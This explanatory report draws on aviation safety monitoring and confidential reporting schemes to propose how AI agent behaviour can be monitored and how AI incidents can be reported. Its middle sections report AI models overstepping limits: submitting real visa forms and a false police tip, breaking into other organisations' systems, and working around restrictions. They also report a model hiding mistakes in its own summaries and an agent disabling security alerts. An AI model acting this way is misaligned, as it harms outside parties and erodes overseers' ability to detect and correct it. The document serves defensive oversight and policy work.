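1. Set limits. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, recommends that an airliner have its landing gear and flaps in position by 1,000 feet above the airport, or 500 feet in good visibility. It should be descending at no more than 1,000 feet a minute and flying between its reference landing speed and 20 knots above it.
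2. Flag exceedances. Software checks every flight against the limits, and an analyst discards alerts that come from faulty sensors.
3. Grade them. An airline might grade an approach 22 knots above the reference speed as minor, and one 40 knots above it with the flaps still moving as severe.
4. Strip identities. The analysts work with data that doesn't name the crew.
5. Follow trends. They compare rates by airport, runway, aircraft type and month.
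6. Change training or procedures, then check whether the rate falls.

Suppose an airline flies 10,000 approaches a month and 300 of them (3 percent) are unstable. At one airport, 90 out of 600 are unstable (15 percent), compared with about 2 percent everywhere else. Nobody could find this problem by looking at just one of those 90 landings. Several crews explain that controllers there keep them high until late in the approach. Retraining the pilots would help a little, but the better fix is to ask air traffic control to let aircraft descend earlier. If the rate then drops to 5 percent and stays there, the change probably worked.

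### Protected data, pooled data and observers

Pilots have reason to dislike this kind of monitoring because it records their mistakes on every flight. In 2001 the FAA adopted a rule that it would not use data from an approved monitoring program to punish an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. At many US airlines, only a "gatekeeper", often a pilot from the union, can match a flight to its crew and ask them what happened. International standards require airlines to monitor their larger aircraft, but the US programs are voluntary, so they depend heavily on these protections.

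A single airline may have too few flights at an airport to notice a problem there, so the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) has pooled flight data and voluntary safety reports from US airlines since 2007. The nonprofit MITRE runs it for the FAA. An airline can compare its own rate of unstable approaches with the industry's, but it can't see a competitor's. Analysts can also search for places where many airlines get the same warning, such as an alert that the ground is close. Someone still has to act on the findings. Before the 2025 midair collision near Washington, known warning signs did not lead to action in time.

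Flight data doesn't show a mistake that the crew corrected before it affected the aircraft. If a captain enters the wrong altitude and the first officer notices, the recording may look normal. Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA), which researchers at the University of Texas developed with airlines in the 1990s, can catch these mistakes. Trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and note the hazards the crew met, the errors they made, and how they dealt with both. Crews can decline to be observed, and the observers leave out names and flight numbers. People may behave better when observed, so a LOSA probably undercounts some errors.

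### When harmless departures start to seem normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how NASA and its contractor came to accept damage to rubber seals in the space shuttle's rocket boosters. Engineers first saw the damage in 1981. Each safe return made the next case of damage look more acceptable, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven astronauts died.

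The same thing can happen in a two-person crew. In May 2014, a Gulfstream jet crashed on takeoff at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had not released the lock that holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked, and a standard check of the controls would have revealed the mistake. The NTSB examined the quick access recorder and found that the pilots had skipped the full check before 98 percent of their previous 175 takeoffs. The recorder held this data before the crash, and even a very simple monitoring program would have flagged the skipped checks.

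Monitoring alone doesn't stop crews from coming to treat departures from safety limits as normal. Airlines had been counting unstable approaches for years when a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study found that crews broke off only about 3 percent of them, although airline policies generally required it. Crews that land safely from an unstable approach learn that continuing usually works.

In AI, normalization could happen when a dashboard shows 30 blocked network requests every day. An engineer investigates each one in the first week, but by the third month nobody does. A team that is tired of alerts may also raise the alert threshold, which reduces the number of alerts without changing the agent. Sometimes the old threshold was wrong, but it helps to require a written reason and approval from someone outside the team for any change, and to keep showing the rate under the old threshold on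 the dashboard for a while.

### Twenty visa forms and a false police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which its Claude models had taken unintended actions on live websites. In one, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model accidentally closed it, and the model submitted the real form instead, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic didn't name the agency. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reported that the State Department separately said an Anthropic test model had filed 19 visa applications in August 2025 and another in May 2026. The applications were incomplete and the department never processed them, according to Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake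 Homicide Tip to Police*.

The second case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had asked to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through the page's form. It wrote that it recalled "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and no investigator had seen it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

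Anthropic found most of these cases by searching old transcripts. It began in July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, with cybersecurity tests in which the models should have had no internet access. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, that first search found six affected runs out of 141,006, in three incidents in which Claude broke into other organizations' systems. Anthropic said it had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, to save time, and that the agent missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, from January.

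The company then widened the search to tests in which it had deliberately given models internet access, and finally to less serious events. On September 28, this search found the police tip, which had gone unnoticed for 72 days. The visa forms probably went unnoticed for much longer. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) cites a Federal Trade Commission statement that Anthropic discovered the misuse of government systems in late September. If that includes the 19 forms from August 2025, they went unnoticed for about 13 months. A company that deleted its logs after 12 months could not have found them, so 12 months may be too short a time to keep logs of tests on the open internet.

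Routine monitoring missed the break-ins largely because nobody was checking the logs as the tests ran. Anthropic and its evaluation partner believed the test machines were offline. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The police tip was harder to catch. The model had permission to use the internet, and its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and destructive actions. The instructions didn't mention submitting forms, and Anthropic conceded that they were imprecise, according to Centrum.cz's *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii*. A monitor that looked only for violations of those five rules would not have flagged the tip.

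Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, which seems right, although the police called the delay unacceptable. These cases are still worth studying for the same reason as unstable approaches. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction when it should stop. The same behavior could do much more damage on another website.

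### Writing an agent's scope as measurable limits

A monitor can check an airliner's landing against a reference speed, but it can't measure compliance with an instruction such as "stay within the task" until the operator turns the intended scope into conditions that software can check. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of prohibited ones, because the monitor will flag anything the list's writer didn't think of. If a rule had allowed the agent to read any page but send data only to approved addresses, the police tip would have been a clear deviation.

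Each limit then needs an indicator, a rate that people can follow over time. A company might start with these:

| Limit | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The agent contacts only approved systems | Blocked out-of-scope actions per 1,000 tasks |
| A person approves anything sent to an outsider | Unapproved submissions per 1,000 tasks with web access |
| The agent stops when a safeguard refuses an action | Share of refusals after which it tries another route |
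| The agent uses only the credentials for its task | Uses of other credentials per 1,000 tasks |
| A safety check takes place at least every 50 tool calls | Runs over the limit per 1,000 tasks |
| A monitor covers every run | Share of runs with complete monitoring |

The third indicator measures persistence directly. It would have been useful well before anyone knew about the visa forms, because an agent that often looks for a way around a refusal will eventually find one.

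The overall rate can be misleading if the mix of tasks changes. Suppose agents made 40 blocked requests in 20,000 web tasks one month, or 2 per 1,000. The next month they did another 20,000 web tasks, plus 40,000 tasks that only summarized text, and made 90 blocked requests. The overall rate fell to 1.5 per 1,000. But if all 90 requests came from the web tasks, the rate for those tasks more than doubled, to 4.5 per 1,000. The company should report a separate rate for each type of task.

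OpenAI has published one such indicator. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the model sometimes added instructions to its own working summaries to hide mistakes or misbehavior. OpenAI detected this in 2.15 percent of the summaries it monitored, compared with 0.27 percent for the later GPT-6 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. The drop is encouraging, but it could partly reflect different training tasks or a monitor that works less well on the newer model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models. One remedy it describes is to have different models continue the same real conversations, with identifying details removed. This holds the tasks constant, although a model may notice that the tool results are simulated and behave differently.

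A low number of blocked actions is also ambiguous. The agent may rarely try to leave its scope, or the filter may be missing most of its attempts. The company needs other checks to tell which.

### Immediate checks, later checks and decoys

Some checks have to run before an action takes effect. For example, software can compare a web address with the approved list in a fraction of a second and refuse the request if the address isn't on it. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described both an immediate check that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, and later automated scans of the transcripts.

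Later checks can use more computing power and look at more of the context. Sidhu and colleagues describe providers that screen inputs and outputs in real time, send anything suspicious to slower classifiers, and periodically review logs in bulk. Bulk review can pick up patterns in behavior that looks harmless in a single run. One agent that uploads a file to a public sharing site might have a good reason, but if 40 agents do it in a week, the official way to share files is probably broken. OpenAI found such a case, in which agents working on a spreadsheet couldn't open each other's files and used a public service instead.

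Decoys help detect access that an agent shouldn't have. A company can plant a fake password or a fake customer database and set an alert for any attempt to use it. False alarms are rare because no legitimate task would need the decoy. It's better to trigger the alert on use than on reading, since an agent searching a whole folder may open the file innocently. Decoys work only on the company's own systems, so a decoy could not have caught the police tip.

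People should also read a random sample of ordinary runs, much as LOSA observers watch ordinary flights. They may notice things that no one has written a rule for. OpenAI disclosed that an agent had disabled security alerts after its user told it not to send Slack messages, because it took the instruction to include notifications from the monitoring system. An automated check for malicious behavior could easily miss this kind of misunderstanding, but a person would find it odd.

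Sampling customers' runs raises a privacy problem. Removing names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data treated this way. Airlines offer a reasonable model. Reviewers could see a version of the run with identifying details removed, and only a gatekeeper outside the product team could unlock the rest, for a serious reason. Privacy is a much weaker objection to monitoring a developer's own tests, the source of the visa forms and the police tip.

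### A thousand false alarms a day

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if real deviations are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 1 million runs a day, and 10 of those runs depart from a safety limit. A monitor that flags 99 percent of real deviations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of normal runs would raise about 10 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones each day.

Real deviations flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

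False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

About one alert in 100 is real. At 10 minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take 168 hours a day, the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Those reviewers would spend nearly all their time closing false alarms, and after a few weeks alert fatigue would probably lead them to close real ones too, which is one way that deviance becomes normal.

The usual way to reduce false alarms is to run a second, more careful check on whatever the first check flags. Suppose the second check forwards 95 percent of the real deviations it receives and 2 percent of the false alarms.

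| Per day | First check only | With a second check |
|---|---|---|
| Real deviations flagged | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1% | 32% |
| Review time | 168 hours | 5 hours |
| Real deviations missed | 0.1 | 0.6 |

One person could now handle the alerts, but the company misses about four real deviations a week, up from about one every 10 days. The second check also needs evidence that the first didn't have. If both use the same text and misjudge the same unusual but permitted tasks, the second will pass on far more than 2 percent of the false alarms.

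On October 29, OpenAI described a monitoring system with four stages. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the first stage runs small classifiers on the model's activations, which OpenAI has tuned to miss as little as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If these look suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to test the evidence. For sensitive work, a fourth stage compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. The network logs matter most for the arithmetic above because they do not depend on anything the agent wrote.

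OpenAI also sends the second stage a random 5 percent of the runs that the first stage did not flag. In the example, the first stage misses 0.1 rare deviations a day, so the sample would include one only about every 200 days. Sampling would work much better for a common behavior that the first stage can't recognize. If 1,000 runs a day contained it, the sample would include 50 of them. But the sample also adds about 50,000 runs a day to the second stage. If that stage wrongly flagged just 0.1 percent of them, it would produce 50 more false alarms a day.

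A company can also raise the share of alerts that are real by concentrating on risky work. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, among tests that asked models to attack computer systems. The monitor in the example would produce about 141 false alarms on that set, so roughly one alert in 25 would be real. But a company that watched only its cybersecurity tests would have missed the visa forms and the police tip, which came from ordinary web tasks. It makes sense to check risky work more thoroughly and run an inexpensive check on everything else.

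### How well developers' monitors have worked

Most of the evidence on how well AI monitors work comes from the companies that run them. In its first five months, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories. According to IT Brief UK, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff, and none triggered an alert at the highest level. OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, as well as others they hadn't reported.

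That comparison is useful because employee reports are a partly independent check on the monitor. But employees tend to report failures that are easy to see, and a monitor may find those easily too. However, in a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues, people reported 38.3 percent of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which suggests that people may notice failures monitors miss. Those incidents can include ordinary outages and slow responses, so the figure doesn't measure how many unauthorized actions by agents go undetected. It is still a good reason to keep a way for people to report problems, however good the monitors look.

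After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that, in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it had already studied in detail, so a real case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured system for looking up web addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes a day or more, but an agent could submit many forms in 18 minutes.

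*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of its completions. At a million completions a day, that could still mean almost 100 cases daily. The figure also includes only cases that the monitoring pipeline detected. Outsiders have struggled to get broader numbers. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not answered a question about how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized containers.

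### Testing the monitors

The worst monitoring failures of 2026 were mostly gaps in coverage, and a more accurate classifier would not have fixed them. The Hugging Face breach began in internal cybersecurity tests where OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behavior weren't running, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. At Anthropic, a setting meant only for internal use switched off safety filters for about 50,000 contractors, who had around 133 million exchanges with its models. The setting also stopped flagged traffic from being logged, so no reviewer received it, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. An indicator based on flagged traffic would have shown zero, falsely suggesting that nothing was wrong.

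A company can find runs that its monitor missed by counting runs in two independent ways. If the billing system shows that agents completed 1,000,000 runs yesterday and the monitor checked 940,000, someone needs to find the other 60,000 before trusting the monitor's rates. The list of runs should come from a system that the monitoring team doesn't control. Otherwise a run that nobody registered will be missing from both counts.

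The company also needs to test whether the monitors recognize deviations in the runs they do cover. Staff can insert staged deviations into ordinary work, without telling reviewers which are staged, and count how many lead to an alert and how many to the right response. If reviewers correctly handle 45 out of 50, the whole process works about 90 percent of the time on deviations of that kind. The staged cases should include mild ones, such as a form sent to the wrong address, because staff would learn little about the events that Anthropic took months to find if they tested only dramatic break-ins. Staff should repeat the tests whenever the model, the monitor or the alert threshold changes, and should label the staged cases so that nobody later counts them as real.

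## Setting up confidential, non-punitive reporting for professionals

A log can show that an engineer approved a dangerous command, but usually only the engineer knows why. People in that position tend to keep quiet if they could lose a license or a job by giving an honest account. A reporting scheme therefore has to start by promising which consequences they will not face. The ASRS promise is a good model, but it covers less than people often assume.

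### One report's path through ASRS

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes an incident he reported. He was flying in California when another radio call drowned out part of an instruction from air traffic control. The controller had told him to stay out of the restricted airspace around a major airport, but he thought he had been cleared to enter and flew through a corner of it. Nothing else happened, but the same misunderstanding could have been dangerous on a busier day.

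According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a report like his goes through these steps:

1. The reporter fills in a form, online or on paper. The top part, called the identification strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details. The rest covers the flight and leaves space for an account in the reporter's own words.
2. NASA stamps the report with the date and time. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how much further work it needs.
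3. If the report describes a hazard that others could meet, NASA sends an alert, without identifying details, to an organization that can fix it.
4. Analysts group reports about the same event, and may phone a reporter to clear up details.
5. NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy.
6. Analysts remove any other identifying details, sort the facts into standard categories and check the result.
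7. NASA adds the finished version to a public database and destroys the original.

Every report gets the first reading, but only some go through the full analysis and reach the database. The analysts are pilots, controllers and mechanics, many of them retired. NASA does not let them hold jobs with the FAA, an airline or a similar organization while they work on ASRS.

NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert. In 2023 it passed on a concern about confusing pavement markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport replied that the area met standards, but that it would enlarge and move the painted X so that nobody would mistake the pavement for a usable taxiway.

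The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846, just over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and NASA issued 36 alerts, or one for every 246 reports. In its first quarter of operation, ASRS issued one for every 11. The difference suggests that a new scheme may find many unknown hazards early on, although NASA's criteria for an alert could also have changed.

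The published reports are still one person's version of events. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify them.

### What the FAA promises the reporter

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what a pilot like Accascina gets in return. The FAA will not use an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, and NASA will not give the FAA anything that could identify the people involved. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as radar, it can still investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their license if they meet four conditions:

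- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the pilot in violation of aviation law or regulations during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

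The ban on using reports in enforcement also has exceptions for crimes and accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, without removing the reporter's identity.

If radar had picked up Accascina's detour and the FAA had opened a case, he could have produced his returned strip to show that he had reported in time. The FAA could still have recorded a violation, but it couldn't have suspended his license. After that finding, he couldn't have had the penalty waived for any further violation in the next five years, although the FAA still couldn't have used his later reports against him.

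This promise binds only the FAA, so it does not stop an airline from disciplining a pilot on other evidence or a passenger from suing. The FAA states that nobody has breached the confidentiality of ASRS since NASA took over. One reason may be that NASA holds little it could leak after it returns the strip and destroys the original.

### When company, union and regulator decide together

ASRS is good at spotting hazards across the industry, but NASA can't retrain a crew or rewrite an airline's checklist. Many US aviation companies therefore also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report to a committee at their own company. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) explains that the committee has a company manager, an employee representative (usually from the union) and an FAA inspector.

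The committee investigates each report and decides by consensus whether to accept it and what to do about it. Consensus means that every member finds the decision acceptable, even if some would have preferred another. If they can't agree on a report about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept it.

The FAA takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts. The employee may need extra training or counseling, which should stay out of their personnel file. If they don't complete it, the committee excludes the report from the program. The committee can also recommend changes to the company's procedures. If the company declines, the program keeps a record of its reason. Reporters get closer follow-up but give up some anonymity, because people at their own company may learn who filed.

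The committee must exclude reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or intentional falsification, and the FAA and the company can use everything in them. It must also exclude reports of reckless or deliberate violations, but in these cases the FAA receives only basic facts, such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation. The FAA has to build its own case without the rest of the report or the committee's interviews. The company can't use the report for discipline either, but it can act on evidence it finds independently.

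A small company can share the work of handling reports with others. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) handles ASAP reports for its members. The ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) counted 1,072 reports from 292 members in six months, an average of fewer than four each. A single member would struggle to see a pattern in so few.

### Just culture in European law

European law also restricts the employer. Regulation 376/2014, which governs incident reporting in civil aviation, defines just culture as one in which front-line staff are not punished for actions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training". The definition excludes gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. Employers may not penalize employees or contracted staff because of a report they filed or one that mentions them.

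This protection does not cover wilful misconduct. It also does not cover a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk, combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Each organization must consult its staff representatives and write internal rules for applying these principles. The Regulation does not protect anyone from liability that a court establishes.

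The European Commission reviewed the Regulation after five years and found that it had led to more and better reports, but that organizations had difficulty applying just culture. This is probably in part because the test requires managers who already know how an event turned out to judge whether the risk was "obvious" beforehand.

An AI company would benefit from deciding in advance how to classify some typical cases. An engineer who clicks "approve" on a bad command after 60 harmless ones has made an honest mistake. One who secretly switches off the approval step to finish early has deliberately broken a rule. An engineer who gives an agent an administrator's password after two warnings is harder to classify, though many people would call that gross negligence.

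### Adapting the promise to AI work

Copying the ASRS waiver would do little to protect AI engineers. The waiver is valuable to pilots because the FAA can suspend their licenses. AI engineers don't need a license, and the fines in laws such as SB 53 apply to the companies that develop AI. Engineers have more to fear from their employer, or from a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement. A promise not to punish people who report therefore has to come from the employer or bind the employer by law, as the European rules do.

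The table suggests how the main choices might work for four groups.

| Reporter | Who receives the report | Protection the reporter needs | Where protection ends | What the reporter gets back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at an AI developer | A company committee, with a copy to an outside host | No discipline for an honest error; permission to share confidential details with the host | Deliberate violations, gross negligence, falsified reports | A dated receipt, then the committee's decision |
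| Outside evaluator | The outside host and the developer | No loss of contracts or model access because of the report | Deliberately exceeding the agreed scope of a test | Word on whether other evaluators have seen the same problem |
| Contractor | The client's committee or the outside host | The same rules as employees, written into the contract | As for employees | A direct reply that doesn't go through the staffing firm |
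| Employee of a company that uses agents | That company's committee, with a copy to the outside host | No discipline by the employer; no retaliation by the AI vendor | Knowingly giving an agent forbidden access | Alerts about the same fault elsewhere, and news of the vendor's fix |

A reporting program can easily leave out contractors by accident. ASAP covers them only if their contracts require them and their employer to follow the program's rules. Some of the roughly 50,000 contractors who used Anthropic's models without safety filters may have noticed the models answering requests they should have refused. Someone on a short contract has little reason to report such a problem without a promise of protection.

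An AI company would also have trouble filling the committee. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that the AI industry has almost no labor unions, which help run ASAP. Staff could elect a representative instead, but the regulator's seat would be harder to fill because no US agency supervises AI developers as closely as the FAA supervises airlines.

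Removing names protects a pilot fairly well, because thousands of similar flights take off every day. It protects an AI engineer much less, because only a few companies train the most capable models, and a description of an unreleased model's behavior might identify the company and even the team. The host could publish only the general mechanism behind the hazard, or wait until it has similar reports from several companies. If the hazard is urgent, the host could first privately warn those who can fix it.

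The FAA's 10-day limit suits AI well because it can start when the person becomes aware of the problem. A limit that always ran from the event would have expired long before anyone at Anthropic knew about the false police tip.

### A sample near-miss report

The invented report below is set at a company that uses an AI coding agent. As in ASRS reports, the most important part is the reporter's own account.

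| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identification strip (the host returns this) | Name, phone number and a good time to call |
| Reporter | Software engineer, three years in the job |
| Date | A weekday evening in September |
| System | The vendor's coding agent, with its model and software versions |
| Assignment | Delete old records from a practice copy of the customer database |
| Limits | Practice copy only; a person approves each deletion |
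| What stopped the event | Luck: the reporter's login had expired |
| Most credible bad outcome | Loss of a day's orders from about 40,000 customers |
| Evidence | The session ID; the company has preserved the log |

> I asked the agent to clear old records from our practice database. About an hour in, the password for that database expired. The agent found the details of the live database in a settings file and wrote a command to delete the records there. The approval window shows only the first line of a command, and this one's first line looked like all the others. I had approved about 60 deletions that evening, and I clicked "approve" without opening the full text. My login had timed out, so the click did nothing. When I logged back in, I read the whole command, saw that it named the live database, and rejected it. I should have stopped the agent when it lost its connection. I also think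 the window should show which database a command will change.

The report shows that the safeguard had already failed. The company's log would probably record only that a person refused a dangerous command, which would look like the safeguard working. An analyst could phone the engineer to ask whether the vendor had designed the window that way. If so, every company using the agent would have the same problem, and the host could alert them all. The published version would leave out the session ID, the month and the number of customers.

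### Reporting a mistake and blowing the whistle

Whistleblowing generally concerns someone else's wrongdoing, and a whistleblower usually wants a person or company held responsible. In *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, ASRS director Becky Hooey said that ASRS is not a whistleblowing system or a means of enforcement, and that it emphasizes "why" over "who". The engineer in the sample is reporting a near miss. If her manager had known about the approval window for months and told staff to hide it from a regulator, reporting that would be whistleblowing.

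Using the wrong channel can hurt the reporter. If a whistleblower described a crime on an ASRS form, NASA would pass the report on with their name attached. An AI scheme should explain this risk before the reporter types anything and direct them to the right channel.

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers or colleagues with the power to act. If they have reasonable cause to believe the information, their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting it or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Contractors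 and most product engineers fall outside these provisions, though California's general whistleblower law may protect employees who report illegal conduct.

The European Union's AI Office opened a confidential online channel in November 2025 for reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can use it anonymously and exchange messages with the office. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has barred retaliation for reporting such breaches. The directive covers contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees.

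The main US federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law related to AI, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. The bill lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

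None of these would help the engineer in the sample much, because she has admitted her own mistake, not uncovered a catastrophic risk or, as far as she knows, a breach of the law. Her employer could discipline her for the mistake unless its own policy, a contract or general employment law prevents that.

### The dispute over protecting companies

A company still has reasons to stay silent even if its engineers are protected. The FAA can penalize a pilot personally for breaking a rule, but if an AI agent breaks into a server, regulators and victims are more likely to pursue the company than its engineers. ASRS protects individuals, while most AI proposals, including the safe harbors that GovAI wants governments to test, focus on companies.

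Supporters expect a safe harbor to bring earlier warnings and franker reports. Wei and Heim found that individuals and companies often name legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their top reasons for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit demand evidence from each other. The survey measured what individual doctors expected to do, so it is only indirect evidence about AI companies.

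Aviation has a safe harbor for companies too. Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, the agency forgoes enforcement when an airline finds its own violation, discloses it and promptly fixes the cause. But the FAA also certifies and inspects airlines, so it has other ways to learn what an airline doesn't disclose.

Critics worry that a company could use a safe harbor to escape the consequences of negligence. It could knowingly release an agent with weak safeguards, report each failure on time and never pay a fine. Penalties may also make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 percent, possibly because the laws deterred unsafe practices.

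Another objection came from Justin Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article at CircleID. He pointed out that air traffic controllers can see aircraft without waiting for a report. A body that relied on AI companies to volunteer evidence would have no similar leverage. Accascina agreed this was a good point, but replied that a shared system of record would at least be better than none.

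A promise to waive fines gives companies more reason to report failures when the regulator is likely to discover them independently. In a hypothetical case, a failure could bring a $1 million fine, and the regulator has a 5 percent chance of discovering it without a report. The expected fine is $50,000, so the waiver is worth only that much to the company. If reporting also adds a 5 percent chance of losing a $10 million lawsuit, its expected cost is $500,000, and the company is on average $450,000 better off staying quiet.

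A law that kept the report out of court could remove most of that $500,000 cost, and reporting would then leave the company slightly better off. If better detection raised the chance of discovery to 50 percent, the waiver would be worth $500,000, and the company would have a strong reason to report. So a waiver of fines does little by itself and works best when the company also expects outsiders to find the failure.

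Outsiders can find some failures through victims' logs and independent tests, but a near miss inside a developer's own network may leave no trace anywhere else. Outsiders then depend entirely on the company to disclose it. This strengthens the case for a safe harbor, but it is also when the company risks least by staying quiet.

### Partial protection for companies

Several designs would give companies some protection without granting full immunity.

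| Design | What the company gains | What others can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the report but not the underlying facts | Nobody can use the report against it | Use logs, emails, witnesses and victims' records | The report may tell opponents where to look |
| Protect near misses only | No penalty for reporting an event that harmed nobody | Penalize incidents as usual | Companies may label incidents as near misses |
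| Reduce fines for prompt disclosure | A smaller, more predictable fine | Fine the company in part, and sue it | A small incentive when discovery is unlikely |
| Make protection depend on a fix | Protection that lasts if the repair works | Impose full penalties if the company misses the deadline or the fault recurs | Someone has to check the repair |

Suppose an agent uses a stolen password to enter another firm's server, and the developer files a report admitting that staff ignored two earlier alerts. Under the first design, the victim couldn't use the report in court, but it could still demand the alert records and question the staff. The developer would be no better or worse off than if it had written nothing, so its lawyers would have less reason to object to a candid report.

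Lawmakers would need to decide whether investigators may follow leads from a protected report. ASRS rules forbid this in enforcement cases, but ASAP lets the FAA start an investigation from the basic facts of a report that the committee excluded for recklessness. The ASRS rule encourages more candor, but it can be hard to apply if the enforcement agency has read the report, because the agency may be unable to prove it found its evidence independently. An outside host avoids this problem if it never shares the report with the agency.

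Near misses are the best place to start a pilot. Wei and Heim describe a consensus in the literature that self-reported near misses should not lead to punishment, because nobody was harmed. Protecting these reports would also not deprive any victim of a claim. A sensible first version would protect the report itself but not the underlying facts, and withdraw the protection if the company failed to make the repair it promised. Engineers who reported honestly should stay protected even if their company lost its protection.

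### Where to put a national scheme

Two US groups have proposed a voluntary national reporting hub for AI at NIST. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a hub for companies, researchers, civil society and the public, at an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year. Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a similar case. Because Robusto helped write both memos, their agreement on NIST is weak evidence that it is the right choice.

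Both memos argue that NIST has experience with reporting, since it runs a national database of software vulnerabilities, and that companies trust it because it sets standards but does not regulate them. Croxton and colleagues also considered CISA, but saw no reason to believe it had the expertise to handle harms such as algorithmic discrimination or AI assistance with chemical and biological weapons. They would give organizations earlier or fuller access to others' reports in return for contributing their own, a benefit that a regulator's promise of leniency doesn't provide.

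Wei and Heim's review of nine industries supports choosing a non-regulator, partly because reporters may trust it more. A regulator may also have a reason to discourage reports, since a large number could make it look bad.

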